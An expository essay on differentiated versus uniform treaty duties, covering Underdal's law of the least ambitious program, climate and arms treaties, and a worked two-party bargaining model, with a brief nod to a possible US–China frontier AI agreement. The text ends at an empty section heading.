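# Differentiated treaty obligations as an alternative to a common minimum, from Kyoto to frontier AI

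## Uniform and differentiated duties in treaties

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a government that wants a common rule on pollution, weapons or trade has to find one that the others will sign. By default, the rule is the same for every state. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro, 2013) opens by quoting the 1970 Declaration of Principles of International Law, which holds that states "have equal rights and duties" whatever their economic, social or political differences. The laws of war, for example, bind all belligerents equally, with some exceptions, however unequal the sides and however just or unjust their causes, as *On a Differential Law of War* (Blum, 2011) explains.

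If every party to a treaty must agree to it and carry the same duty, that duty can be no heavier than the least willing party will accept. A minimum duty that applies equally to all parties is a uniform floor. The alternative is differentiated duties, which are obligations in one agreement that differ between parties in size, timing, kind or support received. Governments have used differentiated duties to limit battleships, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases. An agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could also use them.

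### The law of the least ambitious program

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave the difficulty its standard form in 1980, in a book on how governments managed the fisheries of the North-East Atlantic. Where all significant parties must agree, he argued, and where they judge a measure "only on its own merits", they will do no more together than the least enthusiastic of them accepts. This is the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out the assumptions behind it:

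- A decision needs the consent of all the states to which it will apply.
- Governments are roughly rational. They take positions according to the consequences they expect.
- Each government cares only about its own gains and losses, and is indifferent to what others get.

Suppose three states would accept a common cut in some pollutant of at most 10, 20 and 40 percent. A proposal for 40 percent would lose two of them, and one for 20 percent would lose one. Only a cut of 10 percent or less gets everyone's consent, because the most reluctant state prefers no agreement to anything stricter. The phrase "on its own merits" excludes side payments, meaning money, technology or another concession that a party receives in return for accepting a duty. Underdal granted that payments, persuasion and pressure sometimes move a reluctant government, but he still thought that the international system puts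 the burden of proof on whoever wants new rules.

He regarded the assumptions as useful simplifications. The third is the least likely to hold, because military rivals often care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains or loses compared with a rival rather than in absolute terms. A government with this concern may refuse a treaty that would leave it better off.

In 1998 Underdal narrowed the claim. Only a pivotal party, a state without which the agreement would be pointless, has a veto in practice. If any other state stays out, the rest can go ahead without it. Hovi and Sprinz add that even a superpower is not always pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force after the United States had repudiated it. But a treaty can come into force without a state whose participation it needs in order to work, so which states count as pivotal depends on whether the test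 is entry into force or effectiveness.

Consent is required often enough for the law to matter. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 percent of the decision rules written into treaties, but 79 percent of those governments use in practice. Governments that could outvote a holdout mostly choose not to, as qualified majority voting falls from 22 percent of the written rules to 8 percent of those used.

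### Dropping the single scale

The claim that the least ambitious program wins requires a way to rank programs by ambition. Hovi and Sprinz call one program more ambitious than another if, other things being equal, it involves more cooperation: more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more supranational authority. They then draw each program as a point on a line. They concede that real programs may be hard to order this way, and that Underdal's law does not explicitly specify the number of dimensions. But the law requires some ranking, which in practice means a single scale.

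That assumption no longer holds if each party has its own duty. A proposal is then a list of duties, and the three states above could sign one that sets 10, 20 and 40 percent. The reluctant state still accepts only 10 percent, but this no longer limits the other two. Underdal's argument does not cover unequal duties. Hovi and Sprinz discuss four limits of the law (majority voting, existing rules that stay in force if talks fail, cases where unanimity protects the more ambitious option, and the order of voting), but none involves unequal duties either.

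A pivotal party can still veto the whole list if it dislikes its own entry or someone else's. The state that would have accepted a 40 percent cut as a common rule may not accept it while a competitor cuts by 10 percent. The figures in the example describe what each state would do if all did the same, so they do not show what each would accept under a differentiated treaty.

One European case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. In the 1980s the members of what is now the European Union negotiated a directive on large combustion plants, mostly power stations, under the unanimity rule. Britain was the least ambitious member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the other governments compensated Britain's former allies, left it isolated, and won its agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a law favoring the most reluctant. But the directive's duties were very unequal. Stone (2004), in *Common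 But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, reports that Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands had to cut sulfur dioxide by 70 percent from 1980 levels by 2003, while Greece, Ireland and Portugal could raise theirs by 6, 25 and 79 percent. Generous allowances may have been part of the compensation, though neither work makes that connection. Either way, the directive had no common number for the least willing member to set.

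### How duties can differ

According to Castro, the lawyer Lavanya Rajamani divides differentiated treaty provisions into those that vary the central obligations, those that vary how parties carry them out (by setting later deadlines, for instance), and those that give some parties help. The table below uses a slightly finer division, based on what differs. Its examples come from Stone and from Cullet, in *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*.

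| What differs | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the duty | The 1922 Washington naval treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (the largest warships) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. | Stone |
| Deadline | The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting substances ten extra years to comply. | Cullet |
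| Kind of duty | The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty places different obligations on states with nuclear weapons and states without them, for example over acquiring fissionable material. | Stone |
| Financial support | The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity makes developing countries' performance depend on money and technology from developed ones. | Cullet |
| Only the effect | A 1985 European protocol required every party to cut sulfur emissions by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels, whatever effort that took. | Stone |

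A treaty can combine several of these. Grace periods, which give some parties extra years to comply, often come with financial support. When the treaty itself promises that support, it is both a differentiated duty (some parties pay and others receive) and a side payment.

The sulfur protocol, in the last row, is hard to classify. Every party had the same rule, but an equal percentage cut can mean very different tonnages and costs. Stone concludes from this that the line between differentiating and non-differentiating treaties is ambiguous and depends on how one measures equality. A uniform floor therefore also distributes burdens unequally, but its drafters leave the distribution to circumstance.

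A qualifying clause falls between an openly unequal duty and an identical one, and Cullet describes it as the most common form of differentiation in environmental treaties. The biodiversity convention, for example, requires each party to act "in accordance with its particular conditions and capabilities". All parties share the obligation, but how much each must do depends on circumstances that it is largely free to judge for itself. Some commentators dislike such clauses because they see this freedom as the beginning of a weaker kind of law. The Kyoto Protocol went to the other extreme and listed by name the countries with emission targets.

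Lighter duties do not always go to the poor or the weak. The Washington treaty allowed Japan, a smaller naval power, only 60 percent of the tonnage it allowed the United States or Britain.

### Opting out and majority voting

Treaty makers have two other ways to deal with a holdout, and neither of them tailors the duty.

Majority voting overrides the objections of unwilling states. The International Whaling Commission can amend its schedule of rules with three-quarters of the votes cast, and the convention on trade in endangered species can change its main lists with two-thirds. Hovi and Sprinz describe how European talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s, and how moving from unanimity to majority decisions made an ambitious rule possible. The holdouts then had to follow the same rule as everyone else. But states must first consent to a body that can outvote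 them, and they rarely do so when they think the stakes are high.

A state that opts out of a treaty rule by filing an objection has no duty on that point, and the rule stays uniform for the states that remain under it. The line between opt-outs and differentiated duties is not sharp. Stone asks whether a uniform treaty in effect becomes a differentiated one when a state signs it subject to a reservation, a unilateral statement that it does not accept some provision. He is inclined to answer yes, and adds that the matter is only one of definition. The two are still worth keeping apart, because a state that opts out has promised nothing on that point, while a party with a differentiated duty has a lighter or different obligation. The other parties negotiated and ratified that obligation, and may have asked for something in return.

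### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The best-known legal statement of the idea is Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which calls on all states to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem. Under the principle, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" given their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries acknowledge their own responsibility because of "the pressures their societies place on the global environment" and "the technologies and financial resources they command". Stone reads "common" as referring to risks that affect every nation and that every nation affects, and "differentiated" as meaning that nations should not all contribute equally and that the rich should ordinarily contribute more.

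The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature in the same month, put the phrase into a treaty. Under Article 3(1), the parties should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", so the developed country parties "should take the lead".

The two texts are very similar, but governments have argued about the difference ever since. Principle 7 bases unequal responsibility on past and present damage as well as on means. Article 3(1) leaves out the damage and adds "respective capabilities". An earlier United Nations draft of Principle 7 had used a similar phrase, tying each state's share to its "respective responsibilities and capabilities". Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, attributes the change to negotiators taking more care over a binding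 treaty than over a declaration. The United States proposed several amendments to Article 3 to keep the principle from becoming a general rule of law. Cullet notes that the United States had also put on record at Rio that it did not read Principle 7 as creating any obligation for developed countries.

The principle's legal status is unsettled. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, called it a "core guiding principle" for carrying out the climate treaties. The court read it as covering both historical emissions and present capabilities, but held that it "does not establish new obligations". Rajamani points out that the judges avoided deciding whether it is binding law in its own right or only an aid to interpretation.

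The principle gives treaty drafters little guidance. It sets no numbers, deadlines or payments, and governments have derived opposite designs from it: Kyoto's fixed list, and the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses the content of its own contribution. The principle is also narrower than the practice it names, since the Washington treaty differentiated obligations seventy years before Rio without any appeal to fairness toward the poor. Why past damage or present wealth should matter morally is disputed, but bargaining explains much of the differentiation without an answer to that question. Cullet (2010) argues in *Environment and development* that developing countries won their concessions largely because rich countries could not solve global environmental problems without their help. In Underdal's terms, developing countries had become pivotal, and they used that position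 to bargain.

### What unequal duties have to show

In theory, differentiated duties could achieve more than a uniform floor in some respects and less in others. Castro, preparing a statistical test on 23 environmental regimes, proposed three compatible hypotheses. Differentiated treatment would bring more states into an agreement and help them comply, but it would also make the agreement less likely to solve its problem, because lighter duties reduce the total effort.

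Differentiated duties may be harder to agree on than a uniform one, because negotiators must settle a duty for each party instead of a single number, and each party has reasons to plead that its case is special.

Differentiated duties can be hard to adjust when circumstances change. Lawyers call a party's move from a lighter class of duties to a heavier one graduation, and wherever consensus is the rule, it needs the consent of the party that would lose by it. Hovi and Sprinz observe that once a rule exists, unanimity lets the party that most wants to keep it block any change, and this applies to rules that grant lighter duties. Castro likewise expects exempted countries to lobby to keep their exemptions. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the least developed countries had until 2006 to comply, but members extended the deadline to 2013 and then, as Cullet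 records, to 2021.

Do the parties, and the legislatures that must ratify the treaty, accept differentiated duties as fair when a rival visibly does less?

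## How unequal duties can achieve more than a common minimum: a worked model

The example of three states that would accept cuts of 10, 20 and 40 percent left out what each state gains from the others' cuts, so it could not show whether they would sign a list of separate duties. A model with two parties, A and B, is enough to include those gains. The parties bargain over restraint, which could mean tons of pollution not emitted or weapons not built.

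### What each party does alone

Suppose that one of two parties gains b from every unit of restraint, whoever supplies it, and that supplying q units itself costs it cq²/2. The cost of another unit is then cq, which rises with q. Left to itself, the party supplies restraint until this cost equals the benefit b, at q = b/c. Each party ignores what its restraint is worth to the other, so together they supply too little.

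An agreement has this party add x units to that level while the other party adds y. The party's own costs rise by c(b/c + x)²/2 − c(b/c)²/2, which works out at bx + cx²/2. Its extra restraint also brings it a benefit of bx, which cancels the first term and leaves:

gain from the agreement = by − cx²/2

The party gains only from what the other one adds. Small additions of its own leave it only slightly worse off, because it had stopped at the point where one more unit was just short of worth supplying. Dijkstra and Nentjes (2020), in *Pareto-Efficient Solutions for Shared Public Good Provision*, and Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, use benefits and costs of this kind.

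Let A have b = 8 and c = 1, and let B have b = 2 and c = 2. A values each unit four times as much as B does, and its costs rise half as fast. Acting alone, A supplies 8 units and B supplies 1.

These numbers are illustrative, but the unequal starting point is realistic. Chen and Zeckhauser, in *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, examined the pledges countries chose for themselves before the 2015 Paris climate conference. Larger economies tended to promise bigger reductions per dollar of national income, with a rank correlation of 0.34 across 106 countries. Countries more exposed to climate damage did not promise more.

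### One duty for both

Under a uniform rule, both parties add the same amount of restraint, x. A then gains 8x − x²/2 and B gains 2x − x². B does best at x = 1, where it gains 1, A gains 7.5, and total added restraint is 2. At x = 2, A gains 14, B gains nothing, and the total is 4. B will go no higher, because beyond that it prefers no agreement. A does best at x = 8, which would leave B 48 worse off than with no treaty.

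Underdal's law sets the ceiling at 2, the most that B will accept. But B has no reason to offer that much, and where the parties end up between 1 and 2 depends on how they bargain. Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, found a similar disagreement in a model of two nations, one three times the size of the other. Even after the nations agree to cut emissions by equal percentages, they disagree on how large the percentage should be.

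The wording of a uniform rule can also change which party limits the agreement. Suppose the treaty requires both parties to raise their restraint by the same percentage. A already supplies 8 units and B only 1, so A must add eight units for each one that B adds. A prefers an increase of one-eighth, which means one unit from A and an eighth of a unit from B. It will accept an increase of at most a quarter. B would willingly accept a much larger increase, so A limits the agreement even though it cares more about the problem.

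### A separate duty for each

Now suppose the treaty requires 4 units from A and 2.5 from B. A gains 8 × 2.5 − 4²/2 = 12, and B gains 2 × 4 − 2.5² = 1.75. Both do better than at the uniform x = 1, and total added restraint rises from 2 to 6.5. B does two and a half times what it would do under its preferred uniform rule, so A's heavier duty is not making up for a reduction by B.

B agrees to more restraint under separate duties because it gets more from A in return for each unit. A uniform rule gives B one unit of A's restraint for each unit of its own, and at that rate B wants to supply only 1 unit. The separate duties give B 1.6 units for each of its own.

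A still prefers the uniform x = 2, which gives it 14 instead of 12, but B does not, because it would gain nothing. Both parties do better than under that rule if A adds 3 and B adds 2.4, which gives A 14.7 and B 0.24. However, A prefers this package to the 4 and 2.5 package, while B prefers the 4 and 2.5 package. Allowing duties to differ can therefore increase the gains available to both parties, but it also gives them more ways to disagree about how to divide those gains.

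A common prediction for such disputes is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over no agreement. With separate duties, that deal has A adding 4 and B adding 2. Dijkstra and Nentjes show that, for two parties with costs and benefits of this kind, another procedure gives the same result. Each party says how much it would supply at a given exchange rate, and a coordinator adjusts the rates until the offers match. Here they match when A must supply two units for each of B's, because at that rate A wants to supply 4 and B wants to supply 2. The equivalence fails with more than two parties, or with differently shaped benefits.

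| Arrangement | A adds | B adds | A's gain | B's gain | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, B's favorite | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform, Nash bargaining | 1.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Uniform, B's limit | 2 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Separate, the main example | 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 1.75 | 6.5 |
| Separate, better for A | 3 | 2.4 | 14.7 | 0.24 | 5.4 |
| Separate, Nash bargaining | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

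In the two Nash bargaining rows, moving from a uniform rule to separate duties more than doubles total restraint, but A's gain falls from 9.6 to 8 while B's rises from 0.9 to 4. A uniform rule limits how much B can extract, because B cannot ask A to do more without doing more itself. The party that cares most about the problem may therefore have a selfish reason to insist on equal duties, even though separate duties would do more to solve it.

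The deal with the most restraint is not always the best one for the parties. Each party would gain slightly more from duties of about 3.5 and 2.3 than from duties of 4 and 2.5, although total restraint would fall from 6.5 to about 5.8. States outside the agreement that benefit from the restraint would prefer the stricter deal.

Chen and Zeckhauser get a similar result with benefit curves of a different shape. In their example, a large nation has four times the population of a small one and supplies sixteen times as much when each acts alone (1.372 units against 0.086). If the two shared the whole cost according to how much each benefits, the small nation would be worse off than with no agreement, so it could credibly refuse. If negotiators instead add to what each nation would do alone, duties of 1.624 units for the large nation and 0.209 for the small one leave both better off. The small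 nation then more than doubles its effort but still contributes disproportionately little.

Not every difference between countries calls for different duties. In Harstad's basic model, some countries face higher costs from the start, but all value restraint equally and their costs rise at the same rate. Bargaining then leads each country to add the same amount to what it was doing alone. Different additions are worthwhile when countries differ in how much they value restraint or in how steeply their costs rise.

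### Side payments

Shifting some of the work from A to B would achieve the same restraint for less money. Under the 4 and 2.5 package, A supplies 12 units in all and its last unit costs it 12, while B supplies 3.5 and its last unit costs it 7. B's costs rise faster than A's, but B starts from so little that it could supply some further units for less than A's last ones cost.

A further unit is worth 8 to A and 2 to B, so their joint gain is largest when the last unit costs each of them 10. This happens when A adds 2 units and B adds 4, for a joint gain of 18, compared with 13.75 when A adds 4 and B adds 2.5. Without a payment, A gains 30 and B loses 12, so B will refuse unless A pays it at least 12, and A will pay at most 30. Splitting the joint gain evenly would take a payment of 21 and leave each party with 9.

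A uniform rule with a payment attached would do nearly as well as unequal duties. If both parties added 3⅓ units, the joint gain would be 16.7, and A could make the rule acceptable to B by paying as little as 4.4. Without a payment, B would accept no more than x = 2, which limits the joint gain to 14. The payment raises the joint gain by up to 2.7, and unequal duties raise it by only another 1.3. For total restraint, unequal duties matter mainly where the parties cannot or will not pay each other, because this uniform rule already adds 6.7 units with a payment, while a uniform rule can add at most 4 without one.

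B's position is common. Finus (2000), in *Game Theory and International Environmental Co-operation*, explains that a country with relatively low costs and little concern about the damage can lose from the plan that is best overall, because it must contribute a lot and benefits little. Parson and Zeckhauser found the same for the smaller nation in their model. With some parameter values, the best overall plan in that model even requires the larger nation to cut less than it had on its own.

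The payment each side can demand also depends on what happens if the talks over it fail. If the alternative is no agreement, the payment can be anywhere from 12 to 30. If the parties can fall back on the 4 and 2.5 package, B needs at least 13.75 and A will pay no more than 18.

One problem with side payments, whether or not they are in cash, is that they reward a country for appointing a negotiator who likes the deal less than its voters do. Suppose the parties split the joint gain evenly, and B appoints a negotiator who sincerely sees the deal as a loss of 16, not 12. The gain to be split shrinks to 14, the payment rises from 21 to 23, and B's voters are 2 better off. If every country does this, the negotiators may see no joint gain and reject a deal that their voters would have wanted. Harstad shows that the temptation grows with the number of countries. When there are very many, allowing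 side payments is worse than forbidding them. Payments are more likely to help when there are few countries and they value the project very differently.

Unequal duties are open to the same maneuver, because a lighter duty benefits a country much as a payment would. Harstad therefore argues that countries may sometimes be better off committing to identical policies.

The timing of payments is a further difficulty. As Finus points out, a recipient that is paid first may not deliver the restraint, and a donor that waits for the restraint may not pay. The recipient is easier to discipline because the donor can suspend the transfers, but that threat does not deter a donor that wants to stop paying. Payment in kind, such as a clean power station, reduces both risks, because the recipient cannot easily use it for anything else and need not act until the donor has built it. The Multilateral Fund,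 set up under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, is a working example of side payments.

### When the parties are rivals

So far each party has cared only about its own gain, the third assumption that Hovi and Sprinz identify behind Underdal's law. Suppose instead that the parties are rivals, so that A loses r and B gains r for every unit by which A's added restraint exceeds B's. Equal duties create no gap, so at the uniform x = 1, A still gains 7.5. Under the 4 and 2.5 package, the gap is 1.5 units, so A's gain falls to 12 − 1.5r and B's rises to 1.75 + 1.5r.

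Once r exceeds 3, A prefers the x = 1 floor. A moderate rivalry is enough to have this effect, since A still values each unit of B's restraint at 8. The objection now comes from A, the party that was most eager for restraint, even though the package would leave it better off than no agreement.

The parties could respond by bringing the duties closer together without making them equal. At r = 4, A rejects a duty of 4 for itself and 2.5 for B, but duties of 3 and 2.5 give A 13.5 and B 1.75. Both again do better than at the common minimum of x = 1, and total added restraint is 5.5 instead of 2. Rivalry narrows the range of differences that both parties will accept, but in this example the range remains wide.

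Rivalry changes the deal with side payments because B adds more than A in that deal. The gap of 2 units now favors A, so the minimum payment B will accept and the maximum A will pay both rise by 2r. But A must then pay a rival, and it may refuse if B can turn the money into an advantage.

This assumes the rivalry concerns only the restraint the treaty adds. If rivalry had already shaped the parties' behaviour before the treaty, the result would be the opposite. A would have held its own restraint down from 8 to 8 − r, for fear of falling behind, and each further unit from B would be worth 8 + r to it. A would then prefer the 4 and 2.5 package to the x = 1 floor however large r became. As in an arms race, rivalry would give both sides more to gain from mutual limits. The harm from relative gains therefore depends on whether the treaty opens a new gap between the rivals or restrains an existing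 competition.

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much relative gains matter. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that they impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. If so, a deal between two dominant rivals is the hardest case. Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, where Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the problem. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, noted that most earlier work had attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want, and he used a simple game to recast it. The number r is an assumption of that earlier kind. It represents rivalry as a fixed preference, but in practice a government's concern about a gap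 probably depends on what the rival could do with it.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, A and B know each other's benefits and costs. Real governments know mainly their own, and each has a reason to exaggerate its costs of restraint, which makes separate duties harder to negotiate.

The model also assumes that both parties keep their promises. If A adds its 4 units and B adds nothing, B gains 8 that year instead of the 1.75 it would gain by complying. If B complies and A does not, A gains 20 instead of 12. If the gains recur every year and one year of cheating ends the agreement for good, a condition set out by Finus implies that a party complies only if it gives next year's gains enough weight relative to this year's. That weight must be at least 0.40 for A and 0.78 for B. Under duties of 4 and 2, it must be at least 0.50 for both. Under the uniform x = 2, B gains nothing by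 complying, so the threat of collapse could not deter it from cheating. A treaty that leaves the reluctant party almost no gain may still get its signature, but that party then has little to lose by cheating.

Even these thresholds are optimistic, because a permanent collapse would also hurt A. After a violation, A would be tempted to forgive B and carry on, and B may expect this. Finus surveyed environmental treaties up to 2000 and found none that set explicit penalties for members that broke their commitments.

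Finally, the model holds b, c and each side's bargaining power fixed, but a real treaty may change all of them. If restraint lets B catch up with A, B can later demand terms that it could not have demanded at the start, and A may foresee this and refuse unequal duties now. Costs can also change, sometimes through a government's own choices. Harstad describes a hold-up problem in which countries invest too little in making restraint cheaper because their partners would then expect more of them at the next negotiation. Fixing duties for a long period removes that disincentive, but it also prevents the duties from being adjusted as the balance between the parties changes.

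## Why tailored duties are harder to agree

Unlike A and B in the two-party model, real negotiators sometimes fail to sign a deal that would help them all. Several economists argue that this happens more often when every party's duty is open to negotiation. If so, a uniform floor may achieve more in practice, even where a tailored treaty could achieve more if signed.

### One number for everyone

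In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, Weitzman (2014) proposed that governments negotiate a single minimum carbon price instead of national emission quotas. Each country would charge the price at home and keep the revenue.

Part of his argument is that quotas leave more to settle, because n countries need n quotas but only one common price. A single number can also serve as a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out enough for each party to expect the others to settle on it. Many different lists of quotas might leave every country better off, but none is the obvious choice.

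Tailored duties also give each government an incentive to bargain for leniency. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and cutting a ton of emissions costs the country that cuts it $5 and is worth $1 to each of the ten. A government that bargains only over its own quota wants a lenient one, because cutting an extra ton costs it $5 and brings it $1. If it bargains over a rule that binds all ten, an extra ton still costs it $5, but the other nine must each cut a ton too, so it gains $10 from the ten tons cut. Weitzman calls this effect of a common rule a "countervailing force" against self-interest.

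Weitzman (2017), in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, worked out which carbon price each country would choose for the whole world. In his simplest case, a country wants a price above the globally efficient one if climate change harms its people more than average, and below it if its emissions respond more strongly than average to a price, because the price then disrupts its economy more. He imagined a world assembly that chose the price by majority vote, weighted by population. Matthew Kotchen roughly calculated that the winning price would be $51 per ton of carbon dioxide, against an efficient price of $40. Weitzman considered the two indistinguishable, given how uncertain the estimates are.

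That result depends heavily on majority voting. In Weitzman's simplest case, a country with half the average damage and an average response to prices wants half the efficient price. Under majority rule the others can outvote it, but if every country must consent, it can keep the price at that level for everyone. The countervailing force makes the least willing party more willing than it would be when bargaining over its own quota, but that party can still set the common minimum, so Underdal's law still applies.

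Weitzman's rule sets the same carbon price for every country, which leads to larger emissions cuts where cutting is cheap. He did not think equal quantities would work, because China and India would reject equal percentage cuts, and the United States and Japan would reject equal allowances per person, which would require them to buy huge numbers of permits from abroad. A focal point therefore requires a measure by which equal treatment looks tolerable to everyone. A carbon price can be that measure, but other subjects of negotiation may not have one. Weitzman conceded that he had "no airtight logic" for preferring prices to quantities, "only a series of partial arguments".

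### Hidden preferences and delay

Harstad's *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (2007) reached a similar conclusion without relying on the psychology of focal points. In his model, tailored duties are a problem because they reward a party for seeming reluctant. An earlier version in his doctoral thesis, *Organizing Cooperation* (2003), sets out the mechanism.

Two regions negotiate how to share the work of a joint cleanup. Each is equally likely to value clean air highly or only a little, and only the region itself knows which. They take turns making offers, and each can wait as long as it likes before making one, although a later deal is worth less to both. If the shares are negotiable, a region that seems eager will have to do more, so an eager region wants to appear reluctant. A reluctant region can prove it is not bluffing only by waiting longer than an eager one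 would find worthwhile.

Suppose the cleanup costs 100 and is worth 150 to an eager region and 75 to a reluctant one, whichever region does the work. (The numbers are illustrative, but the outcomes follow from Harstad's formulas.)

- If both regions are eager, they split the cost equally and at once.
- If one is reluctant, it waits until the deal has lost 27 percent of its value. The eager region then pays 87.5 and the reluctant one 12.5.
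- If both are reluctant, they wait until the deal has lost 55 percent of its value, and then split the cost equally anyway.

Averaged over all possible pairings, the regions' joint gain is about 101. If they had to share equally, neither could gain by waiting, so they would agree immediately and their average joint gain would be 125.

In this example it makes no difference which region cleans, so unequal shares only move costs from one to the other. Unequal shares can be worth the delay if most of the benefit of cleaning stays in the region that does it, because then the region that values clean air more should clean more. Harstad shows that the case for tailoring also strengthens as the two types of region differ more and as the agreement becomes more valuable.

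Side payments let a region show its preferences by proposing who should pay whom, which is less wasteful than showing them by waiting. But they also make reluctance more profitable, since a reluctant region may be paid to take part instead of merely doing less. Harstad finds that when payments are allowed, the regions always do better if their duties can differ. In some cases they would do better still by ruling out both payments and unequal duties, because they would then have no reason to delay.

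Two assumptions in the model favor the uniform rule. The total amount of cleanup is fixed, so a reluctant region cannot dilute the agreement. The model also assumes that both regions gain from an equal split, which leaves out the problem of the reluctant pivotal party. Harstad notes that a region that would lose from an equal split would need a lighter duty or a payment before it took part, which weakens the case for uniformity.

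The regions must also commit to equal shares before they know their own preferences. Otherwise a reluctant region will ask for a lighter share as soon as it learns that it is reluctant. Sovereign states that already know roughly what their preferences are may be unable to make that commitment. The delay arises entirely because neither region knows how much the other values the deal. If they knew, they would agree on unequal shares at once, so better information about the other side makes tailored duties quicker to negotiate.

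### A laboratory test

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared uniform and tailored duties in an experiment in Munich in 2018. The 500 participants negotiated by computer in anonymous groups of four, and their instructions did not mention climate change.

Each player received an endowment of points and could contribute some of them to a group project. A player with endowment w who contributed x ended the round with

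payoff = w − x + a × (total contributed by the group)

Players A, B, C and D had endowments of 200, 120, 100 and 80 points. The return a was 0.4 for A and B, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for D. Each point a player contributed returned less than one point to that player but 2.2 points to the group. C and D stopped benefiting from further contributions once the total passed 300, and A and B once it passed 340. The best total for the group was 300.

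Before contributing, players chose whether to join a negotiation, in which they had three minutes to exchange proposals. Each participant negotiated under one of three procedures:

- **Own pledge.** Each player commits only to a contribution of their own.
- **Tailored package.** Each player proposes a list with a contribution for every negotiator, and a list binds them only if all of them accept it.
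- **Uniform minimum.** Each player proposes a minimum for all negotiators, and the lowest proposal binds them all.

The table shows averages over all players, including those who stayed out of the talks, as percentages of the group's best level. In the unenforced version, players could break their commitments without penalty. In the version with equal players, all four had the same endowment and return, and commitments were enforced.

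| Procedure | Commitments, enforced | Contributions, enforced | Commitments, unenforced | Contributions, unenforced | Contributions, equal players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pledge | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 | 41 |
| Tailored package | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 | 58 |
| Uniform minimum | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 | 57 |

When players were unequal and there was enforcement, the uniform minimum led to far higher contributions than either alternative. Even without enforcement, contributions under the uniform minimum (52 percent) were higher than under the other two procedures with enforcement (45 and 48 percent). Enforcement also raised contributions most under the uniform minimum, by 31 points, compared with 11 for own pledges and 14 for tailored packages.

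Tailored packages did badly because only 43 percent of the talks produced a deal. When players did reach a deal, their commitments averaged 87 percent of the optimum, almost the same as the 89 percent among players who negotiated a uniform minimum. Slightly more players also joined the tailored talks, 88 percent against 82 percent. If every tailored negotiation had produced a deal at the 87 percent level, average commitments would have been about 77 percent of the optimum, a little above the uniform minimum's 73 percent.

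Players in the tailored talks had only three minutes to settle four numbers. When Schmidt and Ockenfels asked them afterward whether they had needed more time, 62.5 percent clearly disagreed and 12.5 percent clearly agreed.

### Why the uniform minimum did so well

Talks over the uniform minimum could not fail, because the lowest proposal took effect automatically. Tailored packages required everyone to accept the same list of duties. The experiment therefore changed both whether duties were equal and what happened when players disagreed. Some of the uniform rule's advantage may come from the automatic procedure rather than from equal duties.

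Schmidt and Ockenfels instead attribute the result mainly to the lack of a focal point for unequal players. As evidence, they cite the version with equal players, where an equal split was an obvious choice and tailored packages and the uniform minimum produced almost the same contributions. But tailored packages improved by only 10 points in that version, while the uniform minimum fell by 26, partly because only 63 percent of players joined the talks. A focal point seems to have helped, but tailored talks, which required four people to accept the same list, still failed about half the time.

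Players in the game also had little reason to want tailored duties. Contributing a point cost any player one point, and the total surplus depended only on the sum of contributions. Moving a duty from one player to another could change who contributed, but it could not lower the project's total cost, whereas in the two-party model it could.

More importantly, even the least willing players would want a high minimum. If all four joined, A and B would want a uniform minimum of 85 points, and C and D would want 75, which was also the best level for the group. The lowest proposal therefore sets a demanding minimum, provided that players follow their own interests. For the three states that would accept cuts of 10, 20 and 40 percent, the same procedure would set a minimum of only 10 percent.

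Participation was also voluntary, so a player who disliked the idea could stay out and leave the others free to set a high minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that bringing unwilling countries into an agreement based on the lowest common denominator "would impede any cooperation". They suggest starting with a club of major economies and drawing in others later through trade measures and financial support. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm in which nobody could stay out. About 60 percent of the groups gradually raised their minimum toward the best level, but the other 40 percent kept it low throughout.

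Whether tailoring is worth the risk of failure depends on how much more a successful deal would achieve. In this game, a successful tailored deal would achieve no more than a uniform one, so tailored talks would have had to succeed about 95 percent of the time to match the uniform minimum's commitments. In the two-party model, bargaining leads to 6 units of added restraint under separate duties and 2.6 under a common one. With those numbers, a success rate of 44 percent would be enough, which is almost exactly the rate the Munich players achieved.

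### Simulated climate conferences

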